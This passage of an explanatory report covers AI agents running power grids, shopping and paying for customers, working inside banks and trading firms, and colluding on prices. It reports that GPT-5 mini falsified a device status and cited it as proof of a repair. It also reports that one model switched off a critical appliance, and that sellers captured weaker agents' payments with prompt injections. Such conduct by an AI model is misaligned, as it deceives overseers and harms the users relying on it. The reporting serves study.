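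1. The agent reads the alarm and proposes disconnecting the overloaded line. The physics check finds that this would overload both remaining lines, so it blocks the command and returns the reason.
2. The agent proposes moving 45 MW of production from the western plant to the eastern one. Each megawatt moved takes a third of a megawatt off the overloaded line, so its flow falls by 15 MW. The check approves the change.
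3. The plants' controllers carry out the change no faster than the generators allow. If the eastern plant can add 15 MW every five minutes, the flow falls to 105 MW after five minutes, 100 after ten and 95 after fifteen.
4. Throughout this time, a relay measures the current in the line. If the overload lasts longer than a set time, say 20 minutes, or suddenly grows much larger, the relay has the line disconnected.

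| Action | West to city | East to city | West to east | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 MW | 70 MW | 40 MW | One line overloaded |
| Disconnect the overloaded line | 0 MW | 180 MW | 150 MW | Blocked |
| Move 45 MW of production | 95 MW | 85 MW | 10 MW | Approved |

This arithmetic leaves out voltage and energy losses. A full check would include them and simulate an outage of each line. This small grid would fail the outage test because neither line can supply the city alone.

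The relay protects only the line. If it disconnected the western line, the eastern one would have to carry 180 MW, and its own relay would soon disconnect it too, leaving the city without power. The hard limits therefore can't make up for an agent that proposes nothing useful. The physics check can't either, because it only blocks bad actions.

Designs differ in what they do after rejecting an action. Rafy's software takes no action and escalates the case to a person or a separately certified controller. The system in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) looks for a safe action close to the one it blocked. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which deals with faults in industrial plants, lets the agents try again but hands control to the plant's safety system if they find no safe plan in time.

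This division of work could address the agencies' warning about language models, since conventional software makes the safety decision. It would not by itself meet their advice to limit what AI controls without a human in the loop.

### How agents perform in grid simulators

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026), the largest of the recent experiments, shows why the check is necessary. It tested five language models on restoring power after a fault. The simulated utility had isolated the damaged section, and each model had to choose switches that would supply other customers by a different route. The model worked from sensor readings, customers' calls and fault indicators, some of which were missing or wrong.

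Across 78,750 runs, a guard checked each proposed connection for overloads, abnormal voltages and other dangers. In the main test, the agents made between 0.16 and 0.21 unsafe proposals per run, or about one for every five or six runs. Of the 15,706 actions the guard rejected in the whole experiment, 96.4% would have caused a physical violation. The guard stopped every unsafe action from taking effect.

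The researchers scored each run from 0 (matching the best plan they could find) to 1 (no better than leaving the power off). Every model scored 0 in at least half of its runs, but in the worst 5% of runs, even the best model scored 0.81 or more. Conventional methods did better on average. With noisy information, an idealised version of utilities' restoration software scored 0.054 and a simple rule scored 0.060, while the best language model scored 0.089. The models were small and far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so a current agent would probably make fewer unsafe proposals.

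Results elsewhere depend heavily on the model and the test. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 resolved every set of violations on the test networks. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent running the older GPT-4o fully repaired only 17 of 39 cases, although it cut total violations from 497 to 237. Its success rate fell from 61.5% on a network with 14 connection points to 23.1% on one with 57, partly because it ran out of permitted steps. Real transmission grids have thousands of connection points. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use simplified cases and that few deal with audits or human approval.

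An agent can also cause harm by overlooking a danger. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false-safe" for an unsupported conclusion that a dangerous grid is secure. The test has 1,035 possible pairs of line failures, but the agent is allowed to run exact calculations on only 80. It gets credit for finding a dangerous pair only if it reports the pair and has a calculation to support it.

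Conventional software sets a high standard for agents to beat. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a controller with no learned decision rule for a 2026 competition, and it kept a simulated grid running to the end in 189 of 208 scenarios. But part of its strategy exploited the competition's rules. The simulator cancelled some attacks on power lines if a line in the same region was already disconnected, so the researchers deliberately kept certain lines out of service. This would not prevent storm damage or sabotage on a real grid, which is a reason to be careful with any score from a simulator.

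### When the check relies on wrong data

A physics check is reliable only if its information is accurate, and an agent with enough permissions can corrupt that information. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) ran nine models through 810 simulated power outages in a home. The best models fixed 94–96% of the faulty devices. But when a television plug would not reconnect, GPT-5 mini sent a message that changed the plug's status to "online", then used that status as proof of the repair. A check that read the same status would have approved the work. Another model switched off a refrigerator that the system had labelled critical.

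Rewriting the prompts did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers used software to do this, one of the best models kept more charge in the household's battery but met only 62% of the critical devices' demand during the outage, down from 84%.

Rafy tested a physics check on 500 proposals from a random generator that he had set to choose unsafe actions most of the time. The physics check blocked all 421 unsafe proposals, while a filter for suspicious text blocked 211 and software that checked only the format of the commands blocked none. But Rafy had used the check's own physics model to decide which proposals were unsafe, so this result shows only that the software worked as designed.

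He then made the model differ from the simulated grid. When measurements of demand were wrong by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions. When the lines could carry 20% less power than in the model, the check accepted 30.1%. Errors in demand partly cancel out across a grid, whereas overestimating every line's capacity always makes the check too lenient.

In the example of the city, a flow of 95 MW on one line passed the check because the line's limit was assumed to be 100 MW. If the line can really carry only 80 MW, perhaps because it is old, that flow would overload it by 19%. The operator could guard against this by limiting every line to 80 MW. But the two lines into the city could then carry at most 160 MW in total, and the city needs 180 MW. No change in production would pass the check, so the operator would have to cut off 20 MW of customers or accept a smaller margin.

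The relay might not help either, because engineers could have set it using the same wrong limit. A temperature sensor on the line would provide independent evidence. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check an AI's output against such alternative readings.

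## Finance: agents that shop and pay for customers

Dots are personal AI agents from OpenAI that can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts their user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its expensive Pro plan. On 2 December it opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A mistaken purchase does far less damage than a mistaken command to a power grid, but the customer, who has no engineers to test the agent, decides what it may do and will often bear the cost if it goes wrong.

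### What happens when a dot buys something

Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the wallet works.

1. The user adds a card once.
2. The agent prepares an order, and the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves the order with a security check such as Face ID. This creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
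4. The card network issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays with the token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI calls its product the first wallet that hides the card from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Because the user is involved in each payment, purchases are at level 4 on the five-level scale of autonomy. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to let the agent buy things without them, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, which would be close to level 5.

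Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) described an earlier checkout inside ChatGPT that also asked the user to agree to every step. OpenAI soon moved away from it and concentrated on helping people find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

Wallet reached Plus subscribers in the United States on 2 December. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager. Many shops keep a customer's card on file, so a signed-in agent may be able to pay without Wallet. Wallet's check protects the user only if OpenAI requires an equivalent check before the agent orders with a saved card.

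### How much agents buy

Agents still place very few orders. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture Song, put their share of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday at less than 1% and thinks it could reach 10% next year. *美国黑五消费* (Huxiu, 2026) gives 0.4% of online transactions, or one in 250. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives about one Black Friday order in 6,150. The estimates probably cover different shops and agents.

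The fraud-prevention company Forter can count the orders that agents place at the shops it protects. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many of these orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, but the earlier number was very small. If agents now place 0.4% of orders, they placed about two in every 100,000 a year ago.

The average agent order on Forter's network was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. This is hard to reconcile with another of Huxiu's figures, that agents account for only 0.2% of the value of online sales. If agents placed 0.4% of orders and spent more than twice as much on each, their share of the value would be about 0.9%. The higher average may come from what people ask agents to buy, since agents' travel orders averaged $509 and their food deliveries $119. It therefore doesn't show that agents make people spend more.

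AI influences far more shopping than it completes. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to retail sites rose 91% in a year, but this counts visits, including those by people who then made the payment themselves. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

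### Why payment systems expect a person

When someone pays by card online, the shop, the card network and the bank can't see the buyer, so they use the card details, the device and the buyer's behaviour on the site to judge whether the cardholder is making the purchase. An agent can look like the programs thieves use to test stolen cards. Forter advises shops not to block every automated browser, because that would also block customers' agents. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may decline or cancel its agents' legitimate purchases.

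Consent is harder to establish when an agent makes the purchase. Someone who presses "pay" below a date and a price can hardly deny having seen both, but an agent's click shows only that software completed the checkout. The user may have wanted the product, or the agent may have misinterpreted the request or bought the product because of a prompt injection on a web page.

British and EU payment rules are based on the assumption that a person is present. For most online payments, customers must identify themselves with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and approve a specific amount and payee. Permission for an agent to buy any flight under $400 fits these rules badly, because nobody knows the airline or the exact price when the user grants it.

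Constantin reports that United Airlines will block AI agents from booking tickets, Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan also block them.

### How Google's protocol records a permission

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of shared rules for payments by agents. It uses "mandates", cryptographically signed records of what the user authorised, in place of the click that would normally approve a payment. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped to develop AP2.

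Suppose a woman in Chicago asks her agent on Monday 1 March for a flight to Denver "next Friday" for under $400, and allows it to buy without asking her again. She means Friday 12 March. In the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. The agent writes its understanding of the request into an intent mandate. This contains a description in ordinary language and an expiry time. It can also name the permitted sellers and require that the purchase be refundable.
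2. The woman reads the mandate and signs it with a secret key on her phone. If anyone later changes a word, the signature no longer matches.
3. The agent finds a flight. The airline replies with a cart mandate that lists the exact flight and price, and signs it to commit itself to the offer.
4. If the woman were present, she would sign the cart as well. Since she isn't, the agent relies on the intent mandate, although the airline can still insist that she confirm.
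5. Her bank and the card network receive a payment mandate, which shows that an agent is buying and that she is absent. The bank can approve the payment, decline it or ask her to confirm.
6. The airline issues the ticket, and everyone keeps the signed mandates in case of a dispute.

The signature proves that a particular text was signed with the woman's key and hasn't been altered since, but not that the text matches what she meant.

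Other schemes deal with different parts of the problem, and one purchase could use several of them.

| Scheme | How it works | Main evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | The user and the seller sign mandates | The user's conditions and the exact order |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs each request it sends to a shop's website | Which agent dealt with the shop |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Mastercard registers agents and issues payment tokens for them | Which agent paid, and with whose permission |
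| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | The shop opens its checkout to the agent, which passes on an encrypted payment token | The order and the payment |

Agents place most of their orders through shops' ordinary web pages instead of a special checkout. On Forter's network, 80% of agent orders were placed this way in the last week of November, up from 15% in early September. Meta launched Muse that month, a free agent that fills in web pages as a person would. By late November, Muse placed 53% of all agent orders, ChatGPT placed 18% through the protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, and Google's agent placed 2%. An order placed through an ordinary web page may not include a signed statement of what the customer wanted.

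### Who pays for a flight on the wrong day

The woman's agent takes "next Friday" to mean 5 March and buys a non-refundable ticket for $380. The wording of the date in the intent mandate determines what the records can prove.

| Date in the intent mandate | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 12 March | The agent broke the instructions she signed |
| 5 March, which she failed to notice | She authorised the flight she got |
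| "Next Friday" | Either reading is possible |

In all three cases the cart mandate shows that the airline sold exactly what the agent ordered. If the intent mandate specified 12 March and the airline's software received it, the software could have detected the mismatch. But AP2 only supplies evidence, while payment law, the card networks' rules and the contracts between the parties determine who bears the loss.

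In the United States, she would probably bear the cost herself. Federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority to do so. She had told the agent to buy her a flight, and the airline had no obvious reason to doubt the agent's authority. She can also dispute a charge for something the seller did not deliver as agreed, but the airline is ready to provide the flight the agent booked, to Denver on 5 March.

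A debit card may leave the customer worse off. Under the official commentary on the US rules, customers who give someone else access to their account are liable for that person's payments, even those that exceed the authority given, until they tell the bank to stop accepting them. The commentary was written with relatives and colleagues in mind, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply it to software.

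UK and EU law gives her a better argument if the mandate said 12 March. A bank must refund a payment the customer did not consent to, and her share of the loss is normally at most £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU. The bank must prove that she authorised the payment, and a record that someone used her card is not necessarily enough. She could argue that she consented only to a flight on 12 March. The bank could answer that she agreed to let the agent pay, and that the agent's bad choice of flight is a matter between her and the company that supplied the agent. If the mandate said 5 March, her claim would fail because she signed it.

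Other consumer rights give her little help. British credit-card companies share liability for a seller's breach of contract on items costing more than £100, but the airline has not breached its contract. The 14-day right to cancel an online purchase in Britain and the EU does not cover flights. A US rule makes airlines either hold a booking for 24 hours or let customers cancel it free within that time, but only if they book at least a week ahead, and her flight leaves in four days. If the agent had instead booked too late a date, she could have cancelled within a day.

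She could also claim against the agent's supplier. British law requires companies to provide paid services with reasonable care and skill, so she would have to show that a careful supplier's agent would have asked which Friday she meant. Few people would sue over $380, and a company's terms may limit what customers can recover, as Doctronic's did for prescription renewals in Utah.

With ChatGPT Wallet, she would have had to approve the order herself, which would have given her a chance to catch the wrong date. But if she had approved it without reading, the record of her approval would count against her. Constantin reports that Wallet keeps a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item, but a valid ticket for the wrong day is not defective. The mistake is easiest to prevent before payment, when the agent could show the date in full or refuse non-refundable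 fares unless the user has explicitly accepted them.

### A simulated market run by agents

An agent can also follow its instructions exactly and still choose badly. To study this, Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market with AI agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 sold for businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A shopping agent could search for businesses, question them, receive offers and pay. The researchers invented all the customers, businesses and prices, and ran each experiment five times.

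They scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is what the customer's request is worth to them, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and *P* is the price. If a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating, *V* is $22. Buying it for $10 at a suitable restaurant gives a utility of $12, while paying $9 at a restaurant without outdoor seating gives −$9. The flight on the wrong day would score −$380, even though it was under the price limit.

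When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total utility in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. This undercuts a common argument for shopping agents, that they can compare far more options than a person has time for.

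The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60–100% of the time across the models and almost never taking the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. It was smaller in the contractor market for GPT-4.1, which chose the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. If the offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. But an agent that doesn't wait can't find out whether a later offer is better, and a business that knows this has more reason to reply faster than to lower its prices.

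In another experiment, some businesses tried to manipulate the shopping agents through the businesses' own descriptions. They used false awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and two prompt injections, one stronger than the other. The weaker injection was an instruction to always choose the business, and the stronger one was a fake emergency in which rival restaurants had an *E. coli* outbreak or were under FBI investigation.

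| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually unaffected by any tactic |
| GPT-4.1 | Mostly resistant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly resistant, but the strong injection won an average of 1.6 of 3 possible payments from it in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Prompt injection often captured every payment, and ordinary persuasion also worked |

These models are at least a year old, and the leading agents of late 2026 are much more capable. Stronger models in the experiment resisted manipulation better than weaker ones, so newer models may resist it better still. The preference for first offers is less likely to disappear on its own, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the hardest to manipulate, chose the first offer every time in some conditions. Software outside the model could reduce this preference, for example by holding offers back until several have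 arrived. The researchers made their market open source, so others can repeat the tests on current models.

### Savings and steering

In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI gives examples of how a dot could save its user money. It could catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It could also notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the store's price-match policy and request a refund once the user approves. That refund would pay for 15 months of ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI gives no figures for what users have saved.

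Agents that shop and pay for customers could plausibly save them money, because many companies profit from customers who don't look for better deals. A saver with £10,000 in an account that pays 1% misses out on £300 a year in interest if another bank pays 4%. An agent could easily do the tedious work of comparing accounts, and could also warn about an overdraft or cancel an unused subscription.

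How a shopping agent is funded may affect whether it finds the best deal. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, according to Constantin. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. If the cut is a percentage, Meta earns more when Muse's users spend more, and nothing when Muse advises them not to buy. If some sellers pay a higher percentage, Meta also gains when Muse recommends them. These incentives don't show that Muse steers users, but users would find steering hard to detect because they see the agent's choice without the offers it rejected. An agent can also favour some sellers without any commission, as the preference for first offers shows.

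### Fraud and sudden withdrawals

Payment tokens make breaking into an agent less useful to a thief, because the agent never holds the card number. They do not protect against a fake shop that persuades the agent, and then its user, to approve a payment. Forter warns that fraud rings use the same automated tools as honest shoppers. Shops therefore have to distinguish a customer's agent from a criminal's, and signed requests help only if someone has checked who runs the agent.

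Agents that manage savings could create a risk for banks. Banks lend out most of the money in their customers' accounts and rely on customers withdrawing only a small part of it on any day. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank in California collapsed because its customers, acting without AI agents, rushed to withdraw their money. They took out $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits.

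Agents could shorten the time between a piece of news and a withdrawal from hours to seconds. Suppose a bank holds £10 billion in savings, and agents manage a tenth of it, with similar instructions to move the money when another bank offers a higher rate. If a rival raised its rate, the agents could withdraw £1 billion in a day, even if no saver was worried about the bank's safety. A false rumour could have the same effect if many agents ran on the same model and read the same web page.

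This danger is hypothetical for now. Few people let an agent move their savings, some financial firms block agents, and deposit insurance gives most savers no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Banks could also offer better rates for money that customers agree not to move. But the switching that would strain a bank also earns the individual saver an extra £300 a year, so regulators can't forbid it without taking away one of the main benefits of using an agent.

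### The Mills Review

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published a review of AI in retail finance in July 2026. The FCA's board had commissioned it from Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director. The review came after members of parliament criticised regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026).

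International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* summarises the review, which forecasts that AI will change how firms operate, how consumers make decisions and which companies hold market power by 2030, and will increase fraud and cyber risks. Research for the FCA suggests that one in five UK adults, or about 11 million people, will probably use AI that acts by itself within goals they have set. The figure measures what people expect to do, and they also voiced concerns about trust and control.

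Mills made seven recommendations for the FCA's board and executives to consider:

- Secure and adapt the "regulatory perimeter", the boundary between activities that the FCA regulates and those it doesn't.
- Strengthen coordination and oversight across the financial system.
- Monitor the move to autonomous AI and adapt the rules.
- Expand the FCA's AI Lab, which supports new systems.
- Put in place the foundations for agentic finance.
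- Use AI agents in the FCA's own supervision of firms.
- Develop a trusted AI service, run in the public interest, that helps people manage their money.

The FCA's perimeter, the boundary of what it regulates, matters most for shopping and savings agents. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, defended its existing approach, which relies on the Consumer Duty, requiring firms to work towards good outcomes for their customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for their areas. Both apply to firms that the FCA regulates. A technology company whose agent only fills in a bank's forms for a customer may fall outside the perimeter, even if the agent decides where the customer's savings go.

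In *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, Salem (2026) sees the review as a significant move away from a hands-off approach to agents that make financial decisions. Alder's comments suggest more continuity, since he presented the recommendations as building on the FCA's existing work. The public-interest service could give people financial help from an agent that earns no commission, if the government or the industry agrees to pay for it. None of the seven recommendations settles who should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

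## Finance: agents inside banks, exchanges and trading firms

Banks, exchanges and trading firms also run their own AI agents, usually where customers never see them. A firm normally bears the cost of its agent's mistakes, so it has more reason than a shopper to test the agent before using it. It can also lose far more money. In 2012, a faulty trading program that did not use AI cost the American firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes.

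### BNY's digital employees

BNY is a US bank that holds securities and moves payments for other financial institutions. In February 2026 it had 134 "digital employees" working alongside about 48,100 people, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). A digital employee can be several agents that BNY has bundled together and given a login and an email address, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). The login lets it open the same programs as human staff and lets the bank restrict what each agent can reach.

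BNY began with agents in two roles, one for coding and one for checking payment instructions, and kept each team's data separate, according to Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025). HR Grapevine (2025) describes the steps in the coding role. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* mentions agents that diagnose stuck payments.

| Job | What the agent does | What a person does |
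|---|---|---|
| Repairing code | Finds a flaw, writes a correction and submits it | A manager approves the correction before it takes effect |
| Checking payments | Checks instructions and identifies problems with stuck payments | A supervisor assigns the work and reviews the results |

The coding agent is at level 4 on the five-level scale of autonomy, because it needs a manager's approval. Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm* describes supervisors who review the payment agents' output, and those agents' level depends on whether the review happens before or after a payment leaves the bank. The timing matters because a bank may never recover money it has sent to the wrong account, whereas it can usually restore the old version of a program. The agents also work around the clock, while a supervisor with a 40-hour week is present for less than a quarter of that time. Work outside those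 hours must either wait for the supervisor or go ahead unseen.

Rachel Lewis, BNY's head of payment operations, oversees nine digital employees and thousands of people. She says in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) that the agents do "very specific repetitive tasks". Such tasks are the easiest to test because most have a right answer.

The figures quoted in praise of BNY mostly describe how widely the bank uses AI. Forrester reports that its staff have had more than 170,000 hours of AI training and that over a third of them have built an agent on the bank's internal platform. Picker and Shah add that people did some of the digital employees' jobs a year earlier. But one digital employee might do a small part of a job or the work of a whole team, so the count of 134 digital employees is a poor measure of the labour saved. Michael Demissie, who runs applied AI at BNY,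 told Forrester that the technology already works. A test of that claim would count the faulty payments the agents let through and the good ones they held up, and compare both numbers with those for the staff who previously did the job.

By February 2026, Anthropic engineers had spent six months at Goldman Sachs developing agents for trade accounting and for vetting new clients, according to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*. The bank's technology chief, Marco Argenti, said the agents were at an early stage and gave no launch date. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* reports that the bank combines Anthropic's Claude model with rules-based software and human oversight, much as Atman plans to do for heart-failure patients. Client vetting is difficult to score because the bank may not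 learn for years that an agent missed a new client's link to a company under sanctions.

### The Binance theft

Giving an agent its own login creates another risk, because anyone who takes over the agent gets its access too. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, more than four times the $1.5 billion that hackers took from its rival Bybit in 2025. According to Binance's findings, the attackers prepared for months and used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The Record reported in November that the FBI had blamed North Korea.

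Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). That would leave about $127 million to replenish, and Binance could have replaced the assets without recovering the stolen coins.

The security executive Ori Segal said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the theft was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. An internal agent often needs wide access to be useful. It also works quickly and at odd hours, so its activity may look normal to the people monitoring the network even when an intruder is directing it.

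Segal also argues that the other steps needed no AI, which supports a more ordinary reading of the theft. Criminals used false job offers and altered software long before language models, and a stolen administrator account might have served these thieves just as well. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. Companies do the same after break-ins that involve no AI, so these repairs also fit the more ordinary reading.

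Narrower permissions for the tool might have limited the theft if it could reach systems that the engineers' own accounts could not. If the engineers could already reach those systems themselves, removing the AI would have changed little.

### Knight Capital and the missing stop

Trading firms let software act without human approval long before they had language models. Knight Capital, which handled share orders for many American brokers, installed new software in its order system in the summer of 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in October 2013 that a technician had missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, incoming orders activated an old function on that server. The function sent orders to the market but no longer counted how many had gone through, so it kept sending them. Within 45 minutes it had turned 212 customer orders into more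 than 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

Human monitoring didn't help. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm's main tool for monitoring risk relied on a person to notice a problem. While trying to fix the fault, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there as well.

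An automatic limit works even if nobody understands the fault. Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average. At that pace, a $100 million limit would have stopped the program in about 40 seconds. An SEC rule from 2010 already required brokers to have controls that block orders above set limits, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule. The rule applies to orders from any source, including an AI agent.

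### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Position limits don't help when every program works properly and the harm comes from how the programs respond to each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extending a standard model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. A few AI traders know what an asset is worth. They trade with people who buy and sell at random and with investors who respond to the price but not to news, while a market maker sets the price. The AI traders can't communicate or see each other's orders.

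Each AI trader uses Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. It estimates how much each possible order earns in each situation. It usually picks the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. After every result, it adjusts the estimate for the order it chose.

The traders can gain by trading less. For example, suppose two of them know that a share is worth $112 when everyone else values it at $100, and the price rises by $1 for every 100 shares they buy.

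| Orders | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 300 shares | $106 | $1,800 each |
| Both buy 400 shares | $108 | $1,600 each |
| One buys 450, the other 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 for the first, $1,350 for the second |

Competition leads both to buy 400, because neither can then do better by changing its own order. They would each earn $200 more if both bought only 300, but either could then gain another $225 by buying 450. When both buy 300, the price stops at $106, further from the true value, and the investors who sell get $2 less per share.

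In the simulations, the AI traders earned more than the competitive profit. Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms for this, which they call price-trigger strategies and over-pruning bias.

A price-trigger strategy relies on retaliation. If the price is $107.50 when restraint should have produced $106, the second trader buys 400 shares in the following rounds. The first trader gains $225 once, but both then earn $200 less per round than before, so the large order leaves the first trader worse off if the retaliation lasts for two rounds. Each program only has to learn that large orders tend to come before poor rounds, and doesn't need a concept of cheating.

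This works only if a trader can tell from the price what the other trader did. A random order for 150 shares would also have raised the price to $107.50, so retaliation fails when there is a lot of random trading. Retaliation also requires many investors who ignore news, because prices then adjust slowly to what the AI traders know.

Over-pruning arises in other conditions, including noisy markets, and involves no retaliation. Suppose the first trader has correctly estimated that buying 450 shares earns $2,025 on average and buying 300 earns $1,800. In one round, random buyers order 700 shares and push the price to $114.50, so the trader loses $1,125 on its 450 shares. If each new result counts for a tenth of the estimate, the estimate becomes:

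0.9 × $2,025 + 0.1 × (−$1,125) = $1,710

The large order now looks worse than the small one, so the trader stops placing it and rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. Bad luck lowers the estimate for the small order less, because that order would have lost only $300 in the same round. If good luck makes the large order look better than it is, the trader keeps placing it until the estimate falls back. Over time, the traders give up large orders that lost money only through bad luck. If they all learn in the same way, they all become cautious, and their profits rise. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this "artificial stupidity" and notes that it persists even in efficient markets.

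### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Other simulations have produced similar results. The 2026 survey cites Calvano and colleagues, whose Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms and learned to keep those prices high by punishing any firm that undercut the others. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which market makers using a more advanced learning method settled on wider gaps between their buying and selling prices than they would have under competition.

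Learning takes a long time, however. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms using a more modern algorithm, which could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. That is nearly 200 years of trading at one round a day, or just over two trading days at one round a second. Even in two days, a real market may change, and the firm would pay for every experiment. In only 36% of the simulations did the programs learn punishments strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable.

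Dou and colleagues' traders also learn only from their own results. A real trading firm could use market data to calculate what a larger order would have earned, which would correct much of the over-pruning. But it would have little reason to do so while its competitors' caution kept its profits high.

Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of it and its variants in the paper, and asks how there can be a secret agreement when the abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". The objection is strong in law, since the main US statute against price-fixing requires an agreement, but weaker in economics, because an investor who sells at $106 instead of $108 loses $2 whether or not the traders agreed. If the simulations describe real markets, regulators would face a harm that existing collusion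 law may not cover.

### Trading agents that run on language models

Over-pruning in its original form is unlikely in a language model, which doesn't start from zero and adjust a table of estimates over thousands of rounds. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about markets, so it may not need those rounds to learn that restraint is profitable.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this with product prices in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms and quickly reached levels above the competitive one without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording substantially changed how high prices went. This is the closest evidence that the result carries over. However, these agents were selling goods and could see their competitors' prices, whereas traders in Dou and colleagues'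 market have to guess at hidden orders.

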